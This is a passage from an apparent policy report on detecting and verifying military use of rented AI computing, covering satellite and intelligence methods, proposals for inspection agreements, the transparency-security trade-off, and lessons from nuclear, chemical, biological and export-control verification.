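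Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. For xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, this gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. At about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100s, that range corresponds to 200,000 to 500,000 chips. An estimate this rough could catch an operator that declared only 20,000 chips, but it couldn't show whether an operator was renting 700 or 900 chips to Chinese customers.

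Ordinary satellite photographs can't show the chips inside a data centre or who is using them, and they show little change once construction is over. Infrared images may help show whether a site is active. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across. Small data centres are often inside existing commercial buildings and may have no distinctive features. Satellite images are therefore most useful for finding large sites that an operator hasn't declared, so that somebody can ask for their customer records.

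### Collecting intelligence from the cloud

A provider's home government may be able to learn much more than an outside researcher. In the United States, the main authority is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The government can compel internet companies to give access to traffic, and email providers to hand over messages from a specific address (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026). The programme has nearly 350,000 targets a year (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). The act also covers information held by American cloud providers (Tan).

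If the National Security Agency suspected that a company in Singapore was renting American servers for a missile institute, it could target the engineers' email accounts and obtain whatever the cloud provider holds on them. Their messages might state the purpose of the work, even if the job on the chips looked like ordinary training. But if the engineers encrypted their files and kept the keys, the provider could hand over only unreadable data. The agency would first need a reason to suspect the company, which might well come from a procurement record.

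The legal basis for this collection has become less secure. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Section 702 expired in June 2026 and that its supporters wanted to revive it through the annual defence bill. They were still trying on 20 November, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Before the expiry, *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (Newsmax, 2026) explained that agencies could technically continue collecting after a lapse under existing court certifications, but that companies forced to cooperate would probably sue.

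### Watching or denying access

If American agencies can observe Chinese customers on American clouds, cutting those customers off would end that source of intelligence. Tan suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open partly to keep observing Chinese technology companies. Open access also earns money for American firms and lets Washington threaten to cut it off later. Tan says Washington can use cloud controls as leverage only once, so imposing them early would give up that leverage for a small immediate gain.

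One argument for denying a military rented chips is that watching it use them doesn't slow it down. In the meantime, it can do harm with the same computing power it would get by buying chips. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, calls cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. Tan adds that closing off rentals would make licences for physical chips more valuable in negotiations with Beijing, because Chinese companies would have fewer alternatives.

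Which argument is stronger depends on the customer. A Chinese AI company that rents thousands of chips for commercial work may accept some risk of American surveillance, and its activity could reveal how far China's leading models have advanced. The PLA has much more reason to avoid an American provider, or to encrypt everything if it uses one. Surveillance is therefore likely to reveal the least about the customers who matter most for military use. Tan leaves open how valuable this intelligence is, and outsiders can't settle the question because the results are secret.

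Export controls can also produce information about buyers. Costello argues that the controls forced Chinese buyers to use more shell companies, new names and rented computing, and that "these adaptations are the intelligence value". Before the controls, an ordinary purchase from an authorised dealer would have attracted little attention. A failed tender also shows which chips a unit needed and couldn't get.

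Since November 2026, American policy has combined the two approaches. The remote access rule restricts large rentals by Chinese companies in foreign data centres, while data centres in the United States remain open to the same customers and within easier reach of American agencies. This may result more from the limits of BIS's authority than from a plan. Neither approach reaches a rental like Paratera's, because the chips are already in China by then and the United States can't compel a company there to hand over records or cut off a customer.

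### How the evidence disappears

Research based on public records can give officials a reason to stop publishing them. *Silicon Twist*, a 2022 CSET study of the PLA's access to American AI chips, drew on thousands of purchasing records. The following year Bloomberg, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Beijing had restricted foreign access to Chinese data partly because such studies had alarmed officials. The restrictions covered procurement documents, company registrations and patents, according to a Journal passage quoted by investingLive. Researchers need these records to identify buyers and trace shell companies.

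Some of the later evidence is now unavailable. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer accessible online, and they withhold references to individual documents because these are sensitive. Withholding the references protects the method but makes the findings harder for other researchers to check. Sellers also remove material. After Reuters contacted Amazon about its Chinese customers in 2024, the company took down several promotional posts without giving a reason.

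A page may be missing because of a technical fault rather than deliberate concealment. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) tested access from 14 countries to all 13,508 official Chinese government websites. More than half were inaccessible from abroad, but only about 10% showed explicit blocking of foreign visitors. Most of the other failures seemed to come from poor network connections and fragmented infrastructure. The paper also found official warnings that foreign analysts could combine harmless documents into something sensitive, much as procurement research does.

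Reuters found 26 relevant procurement and corporate records from 2026, including one on Northwestern Polytechnical's own website, so publication hasn't stopped. The PLA can't easily attract bids from new suppliers without telling them what it wants, and public tenders also help the government control corruption. Buyers are more likely to reveal less in each notice than to stop publishing. They could redact their names, describe a chip only by its specifications, or ask for "computing services" without naming a chip model.

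This makes trends hard to interpret. If requests for Nvidia chips fell by half next year, export controls might have worked, Chinese chips might have improved, or buyers might have learned to leave out the word "Nvidia". Researchers could narrow down the cause by saving copies of notices as they appear and by tracking suppliers as well as chip names, but if a military moved its most sensitive rentals into classified contracts, there would be no public notices of those rentals to save.

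## Verification agreements between states

A military can hide its rentals from outside researchers by moving them into classified contracts. Hiding them is harder if the state has agreed to let another state, or a neutral body, check its data centres. Most research on such agreements concerns limits on very large AI models rather than military rentals. Much of it still applies, because inspectors would examine the same buildings, chips and records.

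### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapt a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. A state first declares its large groups of AI chips and what it used them for. Whoever is checking then has four questions to answer:

- Did the declared jobs run as described?
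- Do those jobs comply with the rules?
- Did the declared chips also run anything else?
- Does the state have other large groups of chips that it hasn't declared?

The system is about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of false job descriptions but only 10% of jobs at hidden sites. A state that knows this will cheat at a hidden site and go undetected 90% of the time. The traffic recorder that Cankaya and colleagues designed, for example, provides evidence of what declared chips did but doesn't address hidden chips.

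For military use, the second question is the hardest, because a truthful description of a job may not settle its purpose.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle help answer all four questions, so a state that defeated one layer would still face the other five.

| Layer | Evidence | Readiness | Use against a small military job |
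|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what the chips ran | Some are on sale, but probably not secure enough against a state | Possible in principle |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Need development; the strongest need redesigned hardware | Possible in principle |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Need development and separate trusted computers | Weak, since the job could hide in the margin of error |
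| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from employees | Could start soon | Weak, since few people would know |
| Staff interviews | Admissions and inconsistent answers | Could start soon | Weak, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Weak, for the same reason |

The last column extends what Baker and colleagues write about small deployments of advanced models. They focus mainly on projects that use thousands of chips for months, but they accept that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications.

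The layers that depend on people are ready soonest because they need no new technology. They work best when many people know the secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft staff, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, but the target-recognition job described earlier might need only one engineer. Baker and colleagues also warn that these layers will weaken as AI takes over engineering work, since there will be fewer people to interview.

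The technical layers could reveal more, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until research advances considerably. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari cites one estimate that built-in meters that count a chip's operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them.

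### What existing hardware allows

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful about chips already on sale. They would use confidential computing, the sealed processing described earlier, to produce fingerprints of the code and data behind each job. The two states would also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The monitored state would send its encrypted data there, the other state would send secret tests, and only the verdict would leave the facility.

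This plan could start with existing chips, but the neutral data centre doesn't exist and somebody would have to inspect all the hardware. Harack and colleagues therefore judge that states couldn't verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to be "very limited" today and still "limited" after the same effort. A ban on targeting work in data centres combines the two problems, because the computing happens in a building that inspectors can visit, but the purpose of the computing depends on a weapon somewhere else.

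Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough for the sealed-processing approach. They cite Intel's report that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's sealed-processing technologies. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. Their caution seems right for an agreement between rivals, since each side could have a national intelligence agency try to defeat the chips' security.

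Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for immature technology. If the state let them in, inspectors could already count the chips in a data centre and install cameras.

### Which methods need permission

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation each requires. States can use five of them without the suspected state's consent: satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require the suspected state to grant access: inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, chip location tracking and automatic reporting by chips, require states to agree on how companies build the hardware.

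When a verification method does not need a state's permission, the state can try to evade it without breaking a promise to cooperate. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could put a data centre underground, disguise its energy use, make its own chips or pay through shell companies. A state that rents computing power may not need to hide anything physical, because the data centre can be in plain view, with a legitimate owner and hundreds of legitimate customers.

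Whistleblowers could help detect violations, and Wasil and colleagues propose rewarding them, following the model of an American securities programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people received $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016. Those informants were reporting a bank to their own government, whereas an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a military computing job might face a treason charge. The agreement would therefore have to make such reports legal. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, limited to questions about compliance.

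### A promise about weapons targeting

If two states each promised that commercial data centres in their territory would run no work for weapons targeting, they would have to turn "targeting" into a rule about models, data or code before anyone could check compliance. For example, they might ban training on images labelled as military vehicles, and any program that ranks people or places for attack.

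Each state would declare its commercial data centres, the number of chips in each, and the customers and end users. For each job, it would declare the chip-hours and provide fingerprints of the program and data. Inspectors would visit sites, count chips, compare customer lists with payments, and interview staff. They could also check building plans for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. They would choose jobs at random, and software in a neutral data centre would search their data for forbidden material.

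Inspecting selected computing jobs would probably expose a provider that openly ran a targeting system for the army. It would also deter a drone company from uploading thousands of labelled tank photographs, since inspectors might pick that job, but it would leave a lot unproved.

Suppose the country has 50 data centres with 10,000 H100s each, which together provide 4.38 billion chip-hours a year. If inspectors could account for 99.9% of that time, the remaining 4.38 million chip-hours would still be enough for about 3,260 jobs like the target-recognition example.

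Inspectors could also examine a job completely and still reach the wrong conclusion. A general vehicle detector contains no forbidden labels, but its owner could sell it to an artillery unit a month later. The Israeli military's translation of intercepted calls on Microsoft's servers would raise a similar problem, since the army used its own targeting systems. A stricter rule banning all translation of intercepted calls would also cover police investigations.

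The promise also doesn't cover military data centres or rentals abroad, so a state could keep it while its army did the same targeting work on a base or on rented chips in a third country.

### Promises that are easier to check

Inspectors could verify a cap on the largest training runs even with much bigger gaps in the records. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilisation. The 4.38 million unexplained chip-hours in the example are only about 6% of that. Inspectors could therefore leave 1% of the country's chip time unexplained and still rule out a run of that size at the declared sites.

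Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical way to enforce such a cap. Operators would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group but very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's text but not the data that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit wouldn't affect the target-recognition job, which would fit inside a single group.

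*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines several of these methods. It would let countries keep using AI chips under supervision, with inspectors, declared workloads and re-runs of those workloads. It could also restrict the numerical precision of calculations to separate AI from other computing. These measures suit the draft's purpose of stopping dangerous AI development, but they would do little to distinguish military from civilian uses of similar AI systems, such as chatbots run by an army and a bank.

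*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesises that computing power is a better indicator of risk in military AI than in AI generally. If so, a cap on computing power would also be a good way to limit military AI. The hypothesis may hold for some systems, but the small jobs described in earlier sections are evidence against it as a general rule.

A ban on military tenants at named data centres is easier to check because inspectors wouldn't have to work out what tenants were computing. They would compare contracts, payments and access records with a list of armed services and known contractors, and one confirmed military account would be a violation. Military users could still evade the check by renting through front companies.

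### Enough transparency, but not too much

Even where inspection could work, a state may refuse it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. The monitoring state has to see enough to catch cheating, but what it sees may also help it attack the monitored state or build forces to exploit that state's weaknesses.

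Let *T* be the chance that monitoring detects cheating. An agreement with inspections is possible only if:

*T*(needed) ≤ *T*(safe)

*T*(needed) is the lowest level of transparency at which a state no longer gains by cheating. *T*(safe) is the highest level at which the monitoring state would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. If a state's own intelligence services already provide *T*(needed), the two sides do not need inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite the naval treaties between the world wars as an example, since spies could count large warships under construction.

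In Coe and Vaynman's case study of Iraq, the condition fails. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that it feared the United States would use these inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. As a result, the inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Because a state may refuse inspectors out of fear for its security, a refusal is weaker evidence of cheating than it appears.

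#### Shared data centres

The trade-off is especially severe in a data centre that serves both civilian and military customers. Two invented examples show why:

| Data centre | *T*(needed) | *T*(safe) | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian customers only | 50% | 80% | Yes |
| Civilian and military customers | 90% | 30% | No |

*T*(needed) is higher at the shared site because permitted and forbidden jobs look alike, so inspectors have to examine them closely. *T*(safe) is lower because some of those jobs are military secrets. Coe and Vaynman call such secrets "colocated" with what the inspectors came to check. A clever inspection method might improve one number, but the gap between them here is 60 percentage points.

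*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument to AI. Even an inspector checking only the size of a training run might learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings support national security. Better technology may not help, because the same analysis that detects violations can extract secrets from harmless-looking records. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about using small satellites and AI for monitoring.

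Daley expects a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, leaving more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement would use that doubt to demand more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

### Governments, providers and host countries

A ban on military renting would need signatures from some governments whose militaries are large customers of commercial clouds. Israel's Ministry of Defense rents from several American companies, and the Pentagon wants its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use. A promise to keep targeting out of commercial data centres could force either government to move work it already depends on.

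American cloud companies also run classified regions, groups of data centres set apart for secret government work. No government is likely to let a rival's inspectors in. A state can move forbidden jobs to these regions if the agreement leaves them out, but *T*(safe) is close to zero if it includes them. The most practical solution may be to treat classified regions as military sites, declare where they are and exclude them from any promise about commercial data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, as Baker and colleagues note, so a similar declaration is conceivable.

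Cloud providers have their own secrets to protect, including customers' files, model parameters and data centre designs. They would not be parties to a treaty between states, so national law would have to require them to cooperate. A contract like Project Nimbus, which reportedly requires the providers to warn Israel about foreign court orders, would conflict with surprise inspections.

A host country can face conflicting pressure from two powers. If a Chinese company rented American chips in Malaysia, for example, the United States might threaten to withhold new chips unless Malaysia opened the customer's records, while China might treat opening them as a hostile act. Baker and colleagues suggest using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperative countries. Fewer governments would then have to take part, but those countries would have another reason to see the agreement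 as a tool of whoever supplies the chips.

It may also be unclear whom to blame for a violation. Baker and colleagues would require providers and host governments to report violations, and would treat a failure to report as a sign of complicity. This would give both a good reason to look for violations. The rule could be unfair to a provider that rents out bare machines and can't see the work done on them, unless the agreement also specified what checks the provider had to make.

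### Withdrawal and penalties

States are most likely to end verification when relations are worst, which also tends to be when they need it most. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear treaty with the United States, a year after invading Ukraine. An agreement on computing could fail faster, because an army could start using a civilian data centre the day its government left the agreement, with no visible change to the building. A state that leaves a missile treaty still has to build the missiles.

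Penalties affect how much inspection an agreement needs. In a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state won't cheat if:

chance of being caught × loss if caught ≥ gain from cheating

If a state would lose twice as much by being caught as it would gain by cheating, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the loss is only 10% larger than the gain, the chance has to be about 91%. When the penalty is weak or uncertain, the monitored state therefore has to reveal more of its secrets so that cheating is likely enough to be detected.

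There is no agreed penalty for military use of rented chips. Baker and colleagues list possible responses to serious violations, from ending one's own compliance to sanctions, export controls and even military attack. For ambiguous findings, they suggest asking for an explanation, then investigating, and only later demanding a pause in computing or imposing partial penalties. Daley proposes agreeing on such steps in advance and adds the suspension of market access. Responses also need to be fast, because suspending market access won't recover a model that an army has already copied.

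### Making inspections safer

Managed access responds to this trade-off by letting inspectors see only agreed places and records. Daley proposes a stricter test called filterability, which says the inspected state should be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and disclosed, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore everything else. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against another state. It would be easiest for narrow questions, such as whether an army appears on a customer list, and hardest for questions about the purpose of a computing job.

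States could also use third-party inspectors. Baker and colleagues think a neutral body would be easier to trust than a rival's officials, but would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. A compromise would be a national inspection office that hires citizens of other countries for interviews. A neutral inspector would still need to enter the building, and the monitored state would worry about who received the findings.

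Separating military and civilian computing is the most promising answer. Harack and colleagues advise states to start now by keeping AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware. If armed forces used only declared military data centres, inspectors could visit the civilian ones with less risk to military secrets, which would raise *T*(safe). Serving any military customer at a civilian site would also be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what each job was for, and *T*(needed) would fall.

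Separation would deprive armed forces of the flexible capacity that makes renting attractive, and it would leave military sites closed to inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to undisclosed places. Contractors and universities are a harder problem, since a company that makes both delivery and military drones would need two sets of rented machines and honest staff to keep them separate.

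States have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarized by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman says that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement possible between adversaries. Such opportunities may be short, which is a reason to develop inspection methods before governments want them.

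### The talks of 2026

The United States and China discussed AI in 2026 but made no public agreement on inspecting data centres or limiting military rentals. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. President Trump said of the American lead in AI, "I'm not looking to open it up."

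An incident channel needs much less access than an inspection system because each government decides what to report, but it would need some of the same groundwork. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. A duty to report rogue AI agents could one day also cover prohibited military customers, but neither government has proposed that.

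In November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. The US Treasury Secretary called it one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government has explained how it will work in practice. Checking compliance would mean looking inside command centres and weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to be weakest. An army could also rent as much computing power as it liked without breaking the understanding, as long as a person made the final decision.

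## How other dual-use technologies are verified

Governments have long experience of checking other dual-use technologies. Inspectors have visited civilian nuclear plants for more than sixty years and chemical plants for nearly thirty, and exporting countries send officials to see what foreign buyers do with sensitive goods. These systems differ in what they count, how easily an inspector can tell military from civilian use, who does the checking, what follows a refusal, and how well they have worked:

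| Technology | What the checker counts | Do military and civilian uses look different? | Who checks | If access is refused | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Only late in bomb-making | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Report to the UN Security Council | Exposed a false North Korean declaration, but didn't stop the bomb |
| Chemical | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Often not | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Members can suspend the state's rights or go to the Security Council | All declared stockpiles gone, but Syria hid part of its programme |
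| Biological | Nothing routinely | Often not | Nobody | A state can complain to the Security Council | A large secret Soviet programme |
| Exported goods | The item and its buyer | Depends on the item | The exporting government | The buyer may lose further supplies | Can find missing goods, but not remote users |
| Satellite services | Terminals and image orders | Sometimes, from the location | The provider and its government | The provider ends the service | Fast cut-offs, but buyers use intermediaries |
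| Rented compute | Chips, hours and customers | Usually not | Mostly the provider | The provider can end access | Few public cases, mostly exposed by outsiders |

### Counting nuclear material

A country can make fuel for power stations and material for bombs in the same plant. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe quote an American official who wrote in 1967 that outsiders could often find nuclear facilities, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". Satellite analysts have the same difficulty with data centres.

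The IAEA's main method is material accountancy, which treats a plant rather like a bank account:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 190 kg and ends with 509 kg, 1 kg is missing. Some of that may be stuck in pipes, and some may be measurement error, so the missing amount is rarely zero. Inspectors therefore need to know how much missing material should worry them.

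The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, which a state would have to process further. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the figures for bomb-ready material are about eight times too high, which would put the plutonium threshold near 1 kg. But both sides accept that physics sets a minimum amount for a bomb.

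Even with a clear threshold, a large plant is hard to check. If it handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1% is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. Chip-hours would be easier to measure because providers count them exactly, but an auditor would be looking for something smaller, such as the target-recognition job described earlier.

Accountancy also covers only the material that a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb programme while the IAEA inspected its declared plants. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which states can adopt alongside their existing agreements. It widens what they declare and lets inspectors visit more places and take swabs for traces of nuclear material. Under Britain's version, published by the UK government (2018), declarations cover uranium mines that supply countries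 without nuclear weapons, and the scale of work at certain other sites connected with those countries' nuclear industries. Inspectors can then check whether a country's mines, factories and power stations are consistent with one another.

North Korea's case shows what this kind of inspection can and can't achieve. In 1992 it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Within months, inspectors' samples exposed the declaration as false, because their chemistry pointed to several occasions. The IAEA asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. The agency's board reported the case to the Security Council in 1993, but no government made North Korea open the sites, and it tested its first bomb in 2006.

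Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Inspectors would then not have to prove what happened at a site they couldn't enter. This approach calls for caution, though, because Iraq obstructed inspectors even after suspending its weapons programmes.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging for the United States and China, where an agreement on computing would matter most, because neither has accepted full nuclear inspection. Both are among the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and these states open their plants to inspectors voluntarily. For 2024 the IAEA could conclude only that material in "selected facilities" in the five states had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards under the agreed terms, according to Nuclear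 Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### Chemicals and a ban defined by purpose

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest legal parallel to a ban on military computing, because it defines a weapon by its intended use. Under the treaty text published by the OPCW, a toxic chemical or an ingredient for one counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Thiodiglycol, for example, is both a solvent for inks and dyes and an ingredient of mustard gas, so a drum of it can be lawful or a chemical weapon depending on what its owner plans to do with it.

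The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors something to observe. A treaty on computing could include a similar condition, which would give legal force to the method described earlier of comparing usage with stated business. It would have the same weakness, because a drone company that passed off tank recognition as crop recognition would use a plausible amount of computing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is also an imperfect parallel because its ban is fairly specific. It forbids using a chemical's toxicity as a weapon, but an army may still use toxic chemicals for other purposes, such as rocket fuel. A ban on all military computing would be far broader and would cover uses such as payroll. A ban only on computing for weapons targeting would be more like the chemical ban.

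Since inspectors can't read intentions, the convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances with very few peaceful uses, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are open to inspection too. OPCW (2025) gives these figures for 2024:

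| Kind of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies its strictest verification to Schedule 1 chemicals, which have few civilian uses. A similar list for computing would be hard to write because an army can do most of its computing with the same software as everybody else. A few programs and datasets might qualify, such as labelled photographs of tanks.

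At an inspection rate of 3% a year, a plant has about a 27% chance of being inspected at least once in ten years, if every plant is equally likely to be chosen. That may be enough to deter a chemical company, because its plant will still be there in ten years. But a computing rental may last only a week, so inspectors visiting data centres at random would almost never arrive while the relevant job was running and would have to check stored records instead.

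Routine OPCW inspections mostly find faulty paperwork. Of the 200 inspections in 2024, 11 raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to declarations. Three plants had been declared by mistake and were not subject to inspection. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six cases. States also report larger shipments of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and the OPCW compares the exporter's figure with the importer's. For 2023, 567 of 807 such shipments, or 70%, showed discrepancies. It is very unlikely that most of these involved weapons. If computing inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, they would have little time for other work.

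### The inspection nobody has requested

For serious suspicions, the convention has a much stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, but the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours of receiving the request.

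No state had ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating it but did not request an inspection. States have preferred narrower missions, such as the visits Ukraine requested to examine suspected chemical attacks. Many governments also haven't made the practical arrangements for a challenge inspection. By May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors could enter the country, and 107 had no record on file of the radio frequencies inspectors could use.

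Governments also have gentler options. Article IX of the convention, in the text published by the U.S. government, lets a member ask the Executive Council to help clarify a doubtful situation, and request a special session of all members if the doubt remains after 60 days. In March 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain jointly requested clarification. Russia responded eight days later, and France was still corresponding with the OPCW about the matter in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026).

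A government that demands a challenge inspection and finds nothing embarrasses itself and probably invites one in return. It may also have to reveal how it became suspicious. The same risks would apply to data centres, so negotiators shouldn't count on a right to surprise inspections that states may be too nervous to use. Routine visits are easier to carry out because they involve no accusation.

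### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme, but the OPCW soon found gaps in the declaration. Over the next decade Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research sites and work on six chemical warfare agents. By the end of 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors in. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that Syria had declared 26 sites, while information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 others might have been involved. In May 2026, the new government helped inspectors find a large quantity of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث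 برنامج الأسد* (2026). By November, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and arranged interviews with witnesses.

The OPCW knew for ten years that Syria's declaration was wrong, but learned much of what was missing only after the government changed. Contradictions in a declaration are good evidence that something is missing, but they may not show what it is or where to look. A similar delay would be worse for computing, because the records of a rental from 2014 would probably be gone by 2026, when Syria's chemical weapons were still there to find.

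### Biology without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose. States may keep dangerous microbes and toxins only in types and quantities that they can justify for peaceful purposes. But the convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992.

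Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that visits wouldn't catch a determined cheater and would put biodefence work and drug companies' secrets at risk. Supporters, including many American allies, thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. The American objection reflects the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe between letting inspectors see enough to detect cheating and keeping secrets safe.

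The talks have never fully recovered. According to CBW Events (2026), a review conference in 2022 set up a working group on seven topics, including compliance and verification. The conference also proposed two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one for international cooperation, but neither is an inspectorate. The group had until December 2026 to finish. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the group's second-to-last session ended on 21 August with a brief procedural report, and that a seventh revision of its main draft followed six days later.

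The same could easily happen with a ban on military computing. Governments might agree on the wording, since a promise about purpose is easy to make, and then fail to agree on access for verification.

### Visiting exported goods

Export controls don't require a treaty. A government can license a sensitive sale on the condition that its officials may visit the buyer. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these visits end-use checks. An officer may visit before the sale to see whether the buyer is a real business, or afterwards to see whether the item is where it should be and is being used as the buyer promised. BIS carries out more than a thousand checks in a typical year, which is few compared with the volume of American exports.

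Under a policy of October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, it starts moving the company to the much stricter Entity List. BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that month. By December it had completed checks on many Chinese companies and took 25 off the list, but it moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because Russia continued to prevent checks. The threat seems to have persuaded China, which still wanted the trade, but not Russia, which had already lost most of it.

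End-use checks suit machines that stay with their user. If an officer visits a factory that bought a precision lathe and finds helicopter parts on the bench, the officer knows what the lathe is being used for. But a visit to a data centre, like the location checks described earlier, can confirm only that every server is in place, not who is logging in to it.

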